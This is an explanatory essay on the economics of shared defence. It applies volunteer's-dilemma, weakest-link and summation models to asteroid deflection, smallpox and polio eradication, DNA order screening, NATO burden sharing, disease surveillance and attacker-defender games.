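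If ten defenders take turns, each bears c one time in ten and expects v − c/10, which in the example is 99% of v, compared with 90% when they all randomise. Rotation suits standing duties, such as keeping a launcher ready for a year. It works poorly for interception, because large asteroids strike so rarely that the first country to serve might never see another take its turn.

Paying whoever acts also helps. If the group refunds half the cost, c/v falls to 0.05 and the chance that none of the ten acts drops from 7.7% to 3.6%. A refund of more than the full cost would lead all ten to act, so it is better to sign a contract with one of them. But someone has to fund these payments, and each country would prefer that the others did.

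The same uncertainty also leads to duplicated effort. With ten defenders in the volunteer's dilemma, an average of 2.26 act, so the group's total effort averages 2.26c for a job that one defender could have done for c. The group therefore risks having no defender, even though more than one usually acts. Naming one provider removes both problems.

Some duplication is worthwhile, however, apart from the insurance it gives against a failed attempt. In Arce and Sandler's better-shot game, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If the first contributes 2 units and the second contributes none, each gets a benefit of 7, so after costs the first has 3 and the second has 7. If the second adds one unit, the benefit to each rises to 9, so the first has 5 and the second still has 7. The second country's help therefore makes the first better off without leaving the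 second worse off. DART and Hera fit this pattern, since Europe built Hera to study DART's impact instead of building a second impactor.

Adding contributors helps only up to a point. In the three-country version, the total payoff peaks at 22, when two countries contribute 2 units each and the third contributes nothing. If the third also contributes 2, the total falls to 21. Arce and Sandler conclude that a better-shot task calls for a small club of providers, which leaves the remaining countries to free-ride.

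Somebody still has to form the club and divide the work. Arce and Sandler give this role to a leader, which could be an international organization or a single country such as the United States. The leader randomly picks one of three plans for two countries, in which they contribute 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 2 and 2, and tells each country only its own part. A country told to contribute 2 expects a payoff of 5.5, whereas it would get 5 if it knew that the other was contributing only 1. This makes the larger contribution more acceptable, but each country's average payoff is still 6, the same as if they tossed a coin to decide who contributes 2 and who contributes 1. For these payoffs, at least, the leader is useful mainly for settling who does what.

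### One provider decides for everyone

A provider that acts alone also chooses when and how to act, and other countries may bear some of the risk. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut who chaired an international panel on asteroid threats, told David that work on a deflection would begin four to seven years before the predicted impact. The chance of a strike might then be only one in five, or one in twenty, and nobody would know exactly where the asteroid would hit. A deflection that fell short could move the impact from one country to another. The first country would want an early launch, while the second might prefer to wait for better measurements, even though waiting increases the push needed to deflect the asteroid.

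The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everybody gains whenever anybody acts, so it leaves out this conflict. Even a harmless test can cause worry. Before DART, National Geographic reports, scientists had to consider whether the test might put Didymos on a collision course with Earth. NASA says it could not have, but people in other countries had to rely on the judgement of the agency running the test.

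Schweickart concludes that no country's military should be in charge, because the public would suspect it of serving national interests. Peter Garretson, a defence analyst whom David also interviewed, would give the job to the US Space Force. He argues that any cooperation would mostly involve nuclear and spacefaring powers, whose armed forces already talk to one another. These contacts might help to coordinate a launch, but they would give no say to a country without rockets that lies under the asteroid's path.

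Countries could agree on the provider, and on the odds of impact that would justify a launch, before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid. Arce and Sandler point out that peacekeeping arrangements can assign responsibility by region before any signatory knows where the next crisis will be. The same uncertainty would help countries agree on asteroid defence, because until astronomers have calculated an asteroid's path, every government must allow that its own territory could lie under it.

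## Tasks that fail at a single gap

Disease eradication is the standard real example of a weakest-link task. A country eliminates a disease when infections stop spreading inside its borders, and the world eradicates it once every country has done so. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, works out how much each country must do. Suppose that one infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. Immunising a share p of the population cuts that number to (1 − p)R₀, and the disease dies out when the number falls below 1. The critical share is therefore

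pᶜ = 1 − 1/R₀.

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical share is about 83%. Eradication requires every one of N countries to reach it:

min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ pᶜ.

Eradicating a disease requires even the country with the lowest immunisation rate to reach a threshold. A country that immunises 99% of its people cannot make up for one that immunises 70%. If the second country has risen to 70% from 50%, it has saved lives at home, but the disease survives because 70% is still below the threshold.

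### What the last smallpox countries cost the others

In 1967 smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, all of them in developing countries. Rich countries had already eliminated it but went on vaccinating, because a traveller could bring it back. This cost the United States about $150 million a year, mostly for the vaccinations and for work missed because of reactions to them. The vaccine also killed about one in a million first-time recipients.

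Some countries stopped routine vaccination before smallpox was eradicated. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, notes that a US advisory committee recommended ending it in 1971, when the disease was still endemic in East Africa and the Indian subcontinent. The committee judged that the vaccine had become a greater danger to Americans than an imported case. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised all countries to stop only after it had certified eradication in 1980. A country could therefore stop vaccinating early if it accepted some risk, but only eradication made it safe for every country to stop.

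The campaign cost about $298 million between 1967 and 1979. International donors paid $98 million and the endemic countries $200 million, according to a case study from the Center for Global Development. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* similarly puts the international funding at about $100 million and the rich countries' share at about a third.

Barrett counts only the donors' money as the cost of eradication, reasoning that the endemic countries would have spent money on control anyway. He compares this cost with benefits of $1.35 billion a year, which are worth $45 billion at a discount rate of 3%, or 450 times the cost. If the endemic countries' spending counts too, the ratio is about 150 to 1, and Barrett's earlier paper put it at 90 to 1.

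The United States alone stood to gain about $5 billion, fifty times the campaign's entire international cost. It had reason to pay that cost even if nobody else contributed, yet the campaign was always short of money. In 1966 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved a budget of $2.4 million a year with only two votes to spare. In the first seven years, donors gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reports that he wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would get the blame.

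Barrett suggests two reasons for the shortage of money. The United States may have held back in the hope that others would pay, and the savings from eradication were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied for them. The first reason is ordinary free riding, which could arise because funding is not a weakest-link task. Every country had to eliminate smallpox within its own borders, but a dollar from Sweden bought as much vaccine as a dollar from the United States. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concludes that the campaign very nearly failed, although theory suggests that neither elimination nor its funding should have been vulnerable to free riding.

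### Closing the last gaps

Many countries were contributing less than their records suggested. In India and in West and Central Africa, health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people, but smallpox still spread widely because much of the vaccine was bad. Breman reports that in 1967 at most a tenth of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met WHO's requirements. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands began to test batches, WHO sent experts to the producers, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the standard. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, considered a reliable vaccine that could survive tropical heat even more important than the celebrated change of strategy that followed. Henderson and Klepac (2013) point out in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated the disease before they had set up the new system.

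The new strategy was to search for cases and vaccinate around them. Workers isolated each patient at home, hired a guard to keep the patient there, and vaccinated everyone living within five kilometres. This required far fewer resources, because a campaign that can find the virus can concentrate on the few places where it is still spreading. It does not have to raise vaccination coverage above the critical share in every district, including districts that the virus may never reach again.

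The number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973: India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia. In India, case reports passed slowly through a hierarchy of offices, and officials sometimes changed them. The eradication programme therefore sent about 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in periodic ten-day sweeps. The first sweeps found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

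Ethiopia was fighting a civil war. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that the country also had little reason to put smallpox first, since the local strain was mild and famine was a much bigger problem. In Somalia, officials refused to report cases until outbreaks had become epidemics. Nomads carried the disease between the two countries, which were fighting over land. Health workers contained more than 3,000 cases before the last one, in the Somali port of Merca, on 26 October 1977.

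### Polio in 2026

The World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, when the disease was endemic in 125 countries. It is still endemic in two, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases of wild polio in 2026 by 23 October, compared with 21 in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan has made progress, with 31 cases in 2025 (WHO EMRO, *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12*, 2026) and six in 2026 by early October, five of them in a single province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

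The Afghan authorities blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan has few cases, but most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so cases of paralysis are a poor guide to where the virus is. In 2025, environmental testing found the virus 651 times in Pakistan and 90 times in Afghanistan, though these numbers also depend on how much each country tests. The virus also travels further, and *Polio Global update* (2025) lists a detection in Germany in October 2025.

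Polio can infect people without causing symptoms, which is one reason it has outlasted its first eradication deadline by more than two decades. Everyone who caught smallpox developed a rash that even schoolchildren could recognise, but wild polio spread in Sudan for more than three years before anyone noticed it in 2004.

The weakest link can also be smaller than a country. In 2003 and 2004, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that the polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs, and they refused to take part in a national vaccination campaign. Polio then spread from Nigeria to at least nine countries that had been free of it. By that time the world had spent more than $3 billion on eradication.

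The benefit of eradicating polio is less certain than it was for smallpox. Barrett's 2004 figures put the saving from ending polio vaccination at $1.5 billion a year, but he makes this conditional on countries being able to stop. The cheap oral vaccine contains live virus, which can spread where few people are immune and occasionally regains the ability to cause paralysis. *Polio Global update* lists recent outbreaks of this kind in Nigeria, Angola, Chad and several other countries. If governments have to keep vaccinating against virus descended from the vaccine, the last endemic countries and the donors both have less to gain from completing eradication. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reported in February that funding gaps were among the threats to the programme.

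### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem when they screen orders, checking whether the requested sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A buyer refused by one supplier can try another, so a single capable supplier that does not screen can undo the work of all the rest. Some writers make the same argument about containing dangerous AI systems. The minimum rule slightly overstates the risk from DNA orders, because the buyer still has to find the supplier that does not screen, and each refusal gives someone a chance to raise the alarm.

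At the start of 2026 the rules in the United States and Europe left large gaps. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Britain's 2024 guidance for suppliers was voluntary. The European Commission had proposed a law in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states had not yet adopted it.

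Suppliers have less reason to screen than countries had to eliminate smallpox. Eliminating a disease protects a country's own people first, while nearly all the benefit of screening goes to people other than the supplier. A supplier that screens also has to pay staff and accept delays, and it may lose customers to a rival that delivers faster.

### Two reasons for a gap

Some defenders hold back only because they don't expect the rest to do their part. Others would do no more even if everyone else had finished, and the two groups can look the same from outside.

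Barrett finds both situations in disease eradication. In the first, which he calls a coordination game, each country is better off eliminating the disease once all the others have. There are two equilibria, one in which every country eliminates the disease and one in which every country only controls it. In the second, a prisoner's dilemma, the last country would rather not eliminate the disease even when all the others have.

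Suppose that ten countries each spend $1 million a year on vaccination and that only one of them still has the disease. At a discount rate of 3%, ending vaccination is worth $33 million to each country and $333 million to all ten. If the final push costs the last country $50 million, it will not make the effort for its own benefit alone, although the ten together would come out $283 million ahead. Barrett adds that as the other countries eliminate the disease, fewer infections reach the last one from abroad, so it has even less reason to act.

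A defender may also be willing to do its part but unable to. India stood to gain about $150 million a year from smallpox eradication, while elimination cost it about $17 million a year. It decided in 1959 to undertake its own programme, but the attempt failed because India lacked the technical and managerial skill, which a bigger reward would not have given it.

A remedy aimed at the wrong problem adds no protection. In the earlier example, the two defenders gain 10 and 4 from success, and each unit of effort costs them 1. If both contribute nothing because neither trusts the other, paying defender 2 to raise its effort adds no protection while defender 1 stays at zero. If both contribute 1.39, the most that defender 2 will contribute for its own sake, a promise from defender 1 to do more adds no protection either.

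The smallpox campaign faced both problems. Cohen describes a 1960 WHO conference that urged all endemic countries to synchronise their programmes. This persuaded some, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start. After 1967, money set aside for smallpox drew countries in, even where the sums were small.

### Standards for defenders who would match

A public pledge can give a defender who doubts the others a reason to expect more of them, if people keep their pledges. So can a minimum standard that somebody checks. In the example, each defender will meet any standard up to 1.39 without enforcement once it expects the other to meet it. But Defender 2 would drop back from the optimal standard of 1.95 to 1.39 unless it faced a penalty or received a payment.

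Varian considers strict liability as a penalty a court could impose. Under this rule, a defender pays for the other's loss whenever the defence fails, however careful it has been. This can work in a summation task, because a fully compensated defender stops contributing, and the optimum requires no contribution from it anyway. But in a weakest-link task, if defender 1 had to compensate defender 2 for its loss of 4, defender 2 would end up with 4 whether or not the defence held. Defender 2 would therefore contribute nothing, and the defence would fail no matter how much defender 1 did.

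Under a negligence rule, the court sets a level of due care, and only a defender who falls short of it has to pay. Suppose the court sets it at 1.95 and defender 1 complies. Defender 2's expected payoff is then 1.48 if it complies too. If it stops at 1.39, it has a one-in-four chance of owing defender 1 the full 10, and its payoff falls to −0.89. So both comply, and neither has any reason to exceed the standard.

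Varian warns that other equilibria remain, and values the standard partly as a focal point, a figure that each defender can expect the others to choose. In this example, the rule also removes the equilibrium in which both defenders give up, provided that careful defenders can collect full damages. If defender 1 contributes nothing, a careful defender 2 is certain to suffer the loss and to recover it, and still has 2.05 after paying for its effort. Defender 2 therefore doesn't have to trust defender 1 before it acts.

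Courts can do little to enforce care against the largest risks. Damages are worthless after a catastrophe that ruins the careless party or destroys the courts, so somebody has to check in advance that enough care is being taken. No court can impose a standard of care on unwilling countries, and WHO's constitution gives it no power to punish members that ignore its regulations. In the polio campaign, WHO has relied on publicly naming the countries and provinces that fall behind.

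DNA suppliers are easier to regulate because they are companies under national law. A compulsory standard would also help a supplier that is willing to screen but afraid of losing business, since its domestic rivals would have to bear the same costs. It would not affect a supplier in a country without such a law unless buyers elsewhere had to avoid that supplier. The American framework placed this kind of requirement on federally funded researchers.

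### Payments for defenders who will not or cannot do more

In the two-defender example, raising effort from 1.39 to the optimum of 1.95 leaves defender 2 about 0.13 worse off and defender 1 about 0.51 better off. Any payment from defender 1 to defender 2 between those two amounts makes both better off, and a payment of 0.32 splits the gain evenly. The payment has to depend on the result. If defender 2 were paid unconditionally, its best effort would still be 1.39, because in this model extra money does not change what protection is worth to it.

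Unconditional gifts can work when the weakest defender does little because it is poor. Simon Vicary showed this in 1990, according to *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016). In his model each player divides its income between private consumption and the public good, and a richer player wants more of both. Suppose a rich country has an income of 100 and a poor one has 20, and each tries to maximise its score, which is the money it keeps multiplied by the level of protection. Alone, each would spend half its income on protection. The poor country therefore spends 10 and the rich one matches it, which gives the poor country a score of 100 and the rich one a score of 900.

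Now the rich country gives the poor one 20. With an income of 40, the poor country spends 20 on protection. The rich country matches that and has 60 left. Protection has doubled, the poor country's score has risen to 400, and the rich country's has risen to 1,200, even though it gave away a fifth of its income. The rich country gains from such a gift only if the two incomes are far enough apart. If they were 100 and 90, it would lose by giving.

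Help in kind can do even better than cash. The rich country could pay for 25 units of protection in the poor country and 25 at home. It would keep 50 and score 1,250, and the poor country would keep its 20 and score 500. Cash does less because the poor country spends half of it on other things, which limits how much the rich country is willing to give.

Caparrós and Finus observe that help in kind in effect turns a weakest-link task into a summation task, because the donor can add its own effort at the weakest point instead of waiting for the country responsible to do more. This also brings the free riding found in summation tasks, and in this example the poor country stops paying for protection altogether. Donors to the real campaigns have avoided that outcome. Barrett reports that in the polio campaign even the poorest countries paid between a quarter and a half of the cost of local work.

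Help in kind also suits defenders who are willing but lack the means. The smallpox campaign gave countries freeze-drying machines, tested vaccine and expert staff. Similarly, the non-profits SecureDNA and IBBIS offer DNA suppliers free screening tools. These lower the cost for a small company that wants to screen, but a company that does not care about screening has no reason to install them.

### When a treaty is stable and worth having

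When there are many defenders, they need a way to decide who pays whom, such as a treaty. Caparrós and Finus study treaties whose members choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

If all the defenders are alike, they do not need a treaty, because the best equilibrium is already optimal. If they differ and cannot pay one another, no treaty that raises protection is stable. Such a treaty would have to include the least keen defender, which would be doing more than it wants and would be better off outside. If members can pay one another, there is always a stable treaty that raises protection and leaves everyone better off than with no treaty.

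Whether a treaty of all the defenders is stable depends on how their interests are spread. One very keen defender makes it more stable, because that defender has a lot to lose if the treaty collapses and can afford to pay the others. One defender with far less interest than the rest makes it less stable, because that defender needs a large payment to stay, but this is also the case where cooperation would gain the most. The numbers below come from applying the earlier success formula to two groups of three defenders. Each group has 18 at stake in total, and each unit of effort costs a defender 1.

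| | Stakes of 2, 8 and 8 | Stakes of 4, 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without a treaty | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance of success if all three sign | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gain in total payoff if all three sign | 2.70 | 0.28 |
| Is the treaty of all three stable? | no | yes |

The first group does better than the table suggests, because a smaller treaty achieves most of the gain. If the defender with 2 at stake signs with one of the others, they raise the level from 0.69 to 1.61, and the third defender matches it out of self-interest. The chance of success is then 0.80, and the total gain is 2.65, or 98% of what a full treaty would achieve. This treaty is stable. The keen member gains 1.48 but has to pay the defender with 2 at stake at least 0.32 of it, while the keen outsider gains the same 1.48 and pays nothing. Each keen defender would therefore prefer the other to sign, much as the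 countries that wanted smallpox eradicated left one another to pay for it.

The main results of Caparrós and Finus also assume that defenders always reach the best equilibrium open to them. Their treaties therefore address defenders' unwillingness to do more, but a group whose members do not trust one another to contribute would still need pledges or an enforceable standard.

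## Tasks in which contributions add up

Contributions add up when one can replace another, as the donors' dollars could in the smallpox campaign. They have to be of the same kind, be able to go wherever the defence needs them, and include nothing that only one contributor can supply. Money usually meets these conditions, and soldiers do if they can reach the threatened border in time.

In the earlier summation example, the defender with the most at stake paid for everything. A country seldom does this, because the more it spends on defence, the less money it has for other things and the greater the sacrifice in buying another unit.

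### Large and small allies

Economists have measured this pattern best in military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) modelled NATO as countries that each pay for their own forces but share the security that their combined forces provide.

Suppose that two countries have incomes of 100 and 80, and that each tries to maximise the money it keeps multiplied by the level of protection. Alone, they would spend 50 and 40. As allies whose spending adds up, they settle at 40 and 20. The larger country has only 25% more income but spends twice as much. Both are better off than alone, although their total of 60 is below the optimal 90. If both spent the same percentage of their income, the arrangement would not last, because they enjoy the same total protection and the larger country, with more money left, would give up more of it for another unit of protection.

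Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction using 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO's purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation is 0.73.

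A large ally also has a weak bargaining position. It values the alliance's forces most, so its threats to withdraw its own are hard to believe, and it could persuade a small partner to add only a little. Zeckhauser later saw the same disadvantage in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep prices high.

### When defence spending also brings private benefits

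Portugal's army gave Portugal something that its allies did not share. The more a country's defence spending benefits only the country that pays for it, the less its allies can rely on that spending. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, review studies that repeated the 1964 test, in which the correlation between size and burden mostly disappears after 1966. They link this to NATO's doctrine of flexible response, under which the alliance would meet an attack with measured force, including conventional troops. American nuclear missiles had deterred attacks on every ally, whereas troops on a border mainly protect the country behind it.

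Other studies compared each ally's share of NATO's spending with its share of the benefits, which they estimated by averaging its shares of the alliance's income, population and exposed borders. The two shares matched in most of the years tested between 1965 and 1999. Sandler and Shimizu find that they no longer matched after 2002, when NATO was expanding and fighting in Afghanistan, and that in 2010 the richer allies again carried a disproportionate burden. But averaging gives income, population and borders equal weight, which is a guess, since nobody knows how much an ally values a safe border compared with a safe economy.

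A more direct test is how an ally reacts when the others spend more. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimate from data up to 2021 that a lasting 1% rise by all the other allies leads an ally to cut its own spending by 0.21% to 0.31% over fifteen years. They consider this effect substantial, and it is much larger than the immediate one, but it is a small fraction of what the simplest summation model predicts. For an ally that accounts for 1% of the alliance's spending, a 1% rise by the rest nearly equals its whole defence budget, so in that model it could cut its budget almost to zero and be as safe as before.

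The amount of free riding also depends on what the money buys. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, find the most free riding in equipment, less in operations and maintenance, and the least in personnel. One possible reason is that soldiers are also useful at home, for example after a natural disaster.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that quarrels between allies can make an alliance stronger, because quarrels give each member private reasons to keep larger forces. The alliance's combined forces will be larger, though less well coordinated.

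### NATO in 2026

The NATO countries that spend the largest shares of their income on defence are now mostly small ones near Russia. NATO expects Lithuania to spend 5.33% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on core defence this year, Estonia 5.1%, Latvia 4.92% and Poland 4.68%, compared with 3.17% for the United States, 2.69% for Germany and 2.22% for France (Bayer, 2026, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP on core*). Size alone would predict the reverse, but the pattern fits the idea that a country pays for the protection it gets from its own forces.

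In absolute terms, the United States still spends more on defence than the rest of the alliance combined. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, puts American spending at about $850 billion, or 57% of the alliance's total, down from about 70% in 2021. Some of that money serves American interests in Asia and elsewhere, so the figure overstates what the United States spends on defending Europe.

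According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by 54% in real terms between 2022 and 2025, and the United States raised its own over the same period. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that in extreme insecurity a country might not cut back when its allies do more, as when Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised. In 2025, though, American spending dipped slightly while the other allies' spending grew by nearly 20%. Those allies may have been replacing protection they no longer counted on, or responding to Russia. Both motives push spending up, so the totals don't show how much each contributed.

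At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the NATO allies promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035. At least 3.5% must go to core defence, as NATO defines it, and up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) forecasts that five allies will reach the 3.5% figure this year and 17 will reach the 1.5% figure.

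The older 2% target shows how allies respond to such a number. Early figures for 2025, reported by the German broadcaster DW, put ten allies between 2.00% and 2.05%. NATO's later data on actual spending showed that three of them, the Czech Republic (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%), had missed the target. A common percentage gives governments something to aim at, but each ally still pays the full price of every unit it adds, so it still has a reason to stop early.

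### Disease surveillance and its blind spots

Watching for new diseases is a summation task as long as every sampling site draws on the same population. Suppose an outbreak starts with one person and doubles every week, and a single site, such as a sewage works where a laboratory tests the water, detects it after ten weeks, at 1,024 infections. Two sites sample twice as many people and detect it a week earlier, at 512 infections. Four sites detect it two weeks earlier than one site would, and eight sites three weeks earlier. It makes no difference who pays for the sites, but each further week of warning costs as much as all the existing sites together.

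Now suppose the world is divided into ten regions and an outbreak is equally likely to start in any of them. Each site can detect infections only in its own region. Nine regions have one site each and the tenth has none. If an outbreak starts in the tenth region, travellers might carry it to another region after ten weeks, and it then has to grow there for ten more weeks before anyone detects it. By then, more than a million people in the tenth region have caught the disease.

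| | Average time to detection | Average infections where the outbreak began |
|---|---|---|
| One site in each of nine regions | 11 weeks | 106,000 |
| Nine more sites in the same regions | 10 weeks | 53,000 |
| One more site, in the tenth region | 10 weeks | 1,024 |

One site in the unwatched region shortens the average detection delay as much as nine sites elsewhere. It also prevents far more infections than those nine would, because a few very late detections account for nearly all the harm.

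Even when every region has some sites, spreading them unevenly raises the average number of infections at detection. In this model, that average is 1,024 multiplied by the average of 1/k, where k is the number of sites in a region. This is the CES formula with ρ = −1, a weaker-link task. Three regions with 2, 5 and 9 sites have an average of 5.3, but they do only as well as three regions with 3.7 sites each.

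The task becomes a pure weakest-link one if health workers can contain outbreaks only up to a certain size, say 2,000 people. The nine monitored regions are then already safe, so more sites there would add nothing, and the world's safety depends on the tenth. Polio went undetected in Sudan because of this sort of gap, which more testing in Europe would not have closed.

A country may also have a reason not to look for new disease threats. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The private benefits of having an army offset the incentive to free ride, but early warning can harm the country that gives it, which adds to that incentive.

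### When the last contributions decide

A threshold changes the incentives in a summation task. Suppose each of the four towns in the opening example has pledged $750,000 towards the $3 million flood-warning station. A town that pulled out would save $750,000 but suffer $2 million of damage, because the other three could no longer afford the station. Even a small cut to one pledge would leave the station short of money, so no town gains by giving less.

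But there are other equilibria. Two towns might pay $1.5 million each while the other two pay nothing, or no town might pay, as before. The towns therefore have to agree on who pays, and trust one another enough to begin. A promise to return the money if the pledges fall short removes the risk of paying for nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a small ally might likewise spend more if it thought its forces could provide the margin of victory. This incentive weakens when nobody knows what the threshold is.

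Vaccination has a threshold too, but no single person is decisive. For polio, the threshold is about 83% coverage. At 80%, each infected person infects an average of 1.2 others, and an outbreak grows. At 84%, the average is 0.96, and the outbreak dies out. The last few percentage points can therefore determine whether an outbreak grows, but they are hard to gain because vaccination benefits the recipient less as the disease becomes rare.

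Raising coverage beyond the threshold is still worthwhile. If each case leads to R others on average, with R below 1, one imported case produces an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in all, counting itself. That is 25 cases at 84% coverage and 2.5 at 90%.

The total can also be misleading if unvaccinated people live close together. Suppose that coverage is 90% among nine-tenths of a country's people and 40% among the rest, who live in communities that mix mainly among themselves. National coverage is 85%, above the threshold, but inside those communities each case leads to 3.6 others and, as with surveillance, extra effort elsewhere does not help.

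### Sharing the cost

Olson and Zeckhauser thought it useless to tell small allies that they ought to pay more, because their low contributions follow from their interests. They proposed that allies split the price of every additional unit in proportion to the benefit each gets. In the example with incomes of 100 and 80, if the larger country pays five-ninths of every unit and the smaller pays four-ninths, each wants a total of 90, which is the optimum.

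The smaller country, however, gains nothing from this. It gets 90 units of protection instead of 60 but keeps 40 instead of 60, so its score stays at 3,600. If its income were 70, it would lose. A 60–40 split would leave both better off than before, though the larger country would then want to stop at 83.

NATO has long shared some costs by formula, including those of common pipelines and supply depots. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and paid 74% of their military budgets, but only 37% of these shared costs. Smaller members tended to pay a larger fraction of their income towards these costs than big ones did. This supports the theory, although the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, so those countries also had a private reason to pay.

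The formula covers very little of the allies' defence spending. According to CSIS, NATO's common funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, less than half a percent of that spending, and the United States pays 14.9% of them. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that American dues would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets. Withholding such a small sum would put little financial pressure on those countries.

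Matching payments work in a similar way. In the two-defender summation example, defender 1 supplies 2.30 units and the optimum is 2.64. If defender 2 paid four-fourteenths of the cost of every unit, which is its share of the benefit, defender 1 would supply the full 2.64. But defender 2's payoff would fall from 3.60 to 2.96, because it would be paying for protection it used to get for free. If defender 2 paid this share only on units above 2.30, both defenders would gain slightly, but defender 1 would have a reason to understate how much it would have supplied without the payments.

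*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* proves that no system of taxes and rewards can produce the optimal effort, keep everyone willing to take part and cover its own costs in every security game. A defender who leaves the scheme still gets much of the protection the others provide, which limits how much the scheme can charge members.

### Liability for the cheapest defender

A court or government that can compel defenders can also fine them for failure. Varian shows that in a summation task the fine should fall on the defender who can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, and should equal the loss to everyone else. In the version of the example where defender 2's effort costs 0.5 per unit, a fine of 10 raises its stake from 4 to 14, so it supplies the optimal 3.33 units. The chance of success rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and the total payoff, excluding the fine, rises from 10.30 to 11.83. But defender 2,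 which used to free-ride, is worse off, so it has an incentive to hide how low its costs are.

The rule also assumes that the liable defender can pay. If defender 2 could pay a fine of only 2, it would stop at 2.48 units. Varian warns that if the fine goes to the victims as compensation, each will seek as much as possible, and an excessive award could leave a victim better off with a failure than without one.

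Placing all the liability on one defender is right only if that defender's cost per unit of effort is constant. If an effort of x instead costs each defender x²/2, they should share the work, each supplying 1.22 units, for a 0.91 chance of success at a total cost of 1.49. If one defender is liable and fully compensates the other, the other does nothing and the liable defender supplies 1.96 units. The chance of success then falls to 0.86, and the total cost rises to 1.93.

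The rule also fails when there are blind spots. If the country with the cheapest laboratories were liable for every outbreak that the world detected late, adding sites at home would do little to reduce its liability. It would have to pay for sites in the unmonitored region, which it could do only if the government there let it in.

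## When an attacker chooses where to strike

An attacker can concentrate all its strength on one stretch of dyke, whereas the sea presses on every stretch at once, and no harder where the islanders have built low. After an IRA bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the group warned the British government that the government would need luck every time, and added, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, quote the statement to explain why governments that fight terrorists face a weakest-link task. Voters often judge these governments by whether they stop every attack. Three days after bombs exploded on trains in Madrid in 2004, the Spanish government lost an election it had looked sure to win.

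### The odds of holding every target

Game theorists study such contests with the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two sides divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the odds for a version in which a defender with budget X must hold all n targets and an attacker with budget Y needs only one. Neither side sees the other's choice, and ties go to the defender. In equilibrium the defender succeeds with probability

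1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY,

X/(2nY) if X is less than nY.

The defender therefore does as well as if it had a single target and faced an attacker with n times the budget. With X = 5 and Y = 1, it holds every target with probability 0.80 if there are two, 0.50 if there are five and 0.25 if there are ten. To keep its chance at 0.80 with ten targets, it would need a budget of 25.

Adding targets hurts this defender only because losing one means losing everything. If each target counted separately, the same budgets would let the defender keep an average of 90% of the total value, whether there were two targets or ten. To hold all ten with a probability of 0.90, the defender would need a budget of 50. Being able to survive the loss of one target can therefore help the defender as much as a tenfold increase in spending.

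Both sides have to be unpredictable. With two targets, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 5 and puts that amount on each, for an average total of 5 units. Each unit that the attacker sends against one target, up to 5, then raises the chance of breaking through by 20 percentage points. Attacking both targets with equal force would take twice as many units without improving that chance, because both have the same defence. So the attacker picks one target at random. It also varies the size of its attacks, because if it always sent 1 unit, the defender could put 1 unit on each target and never lose.

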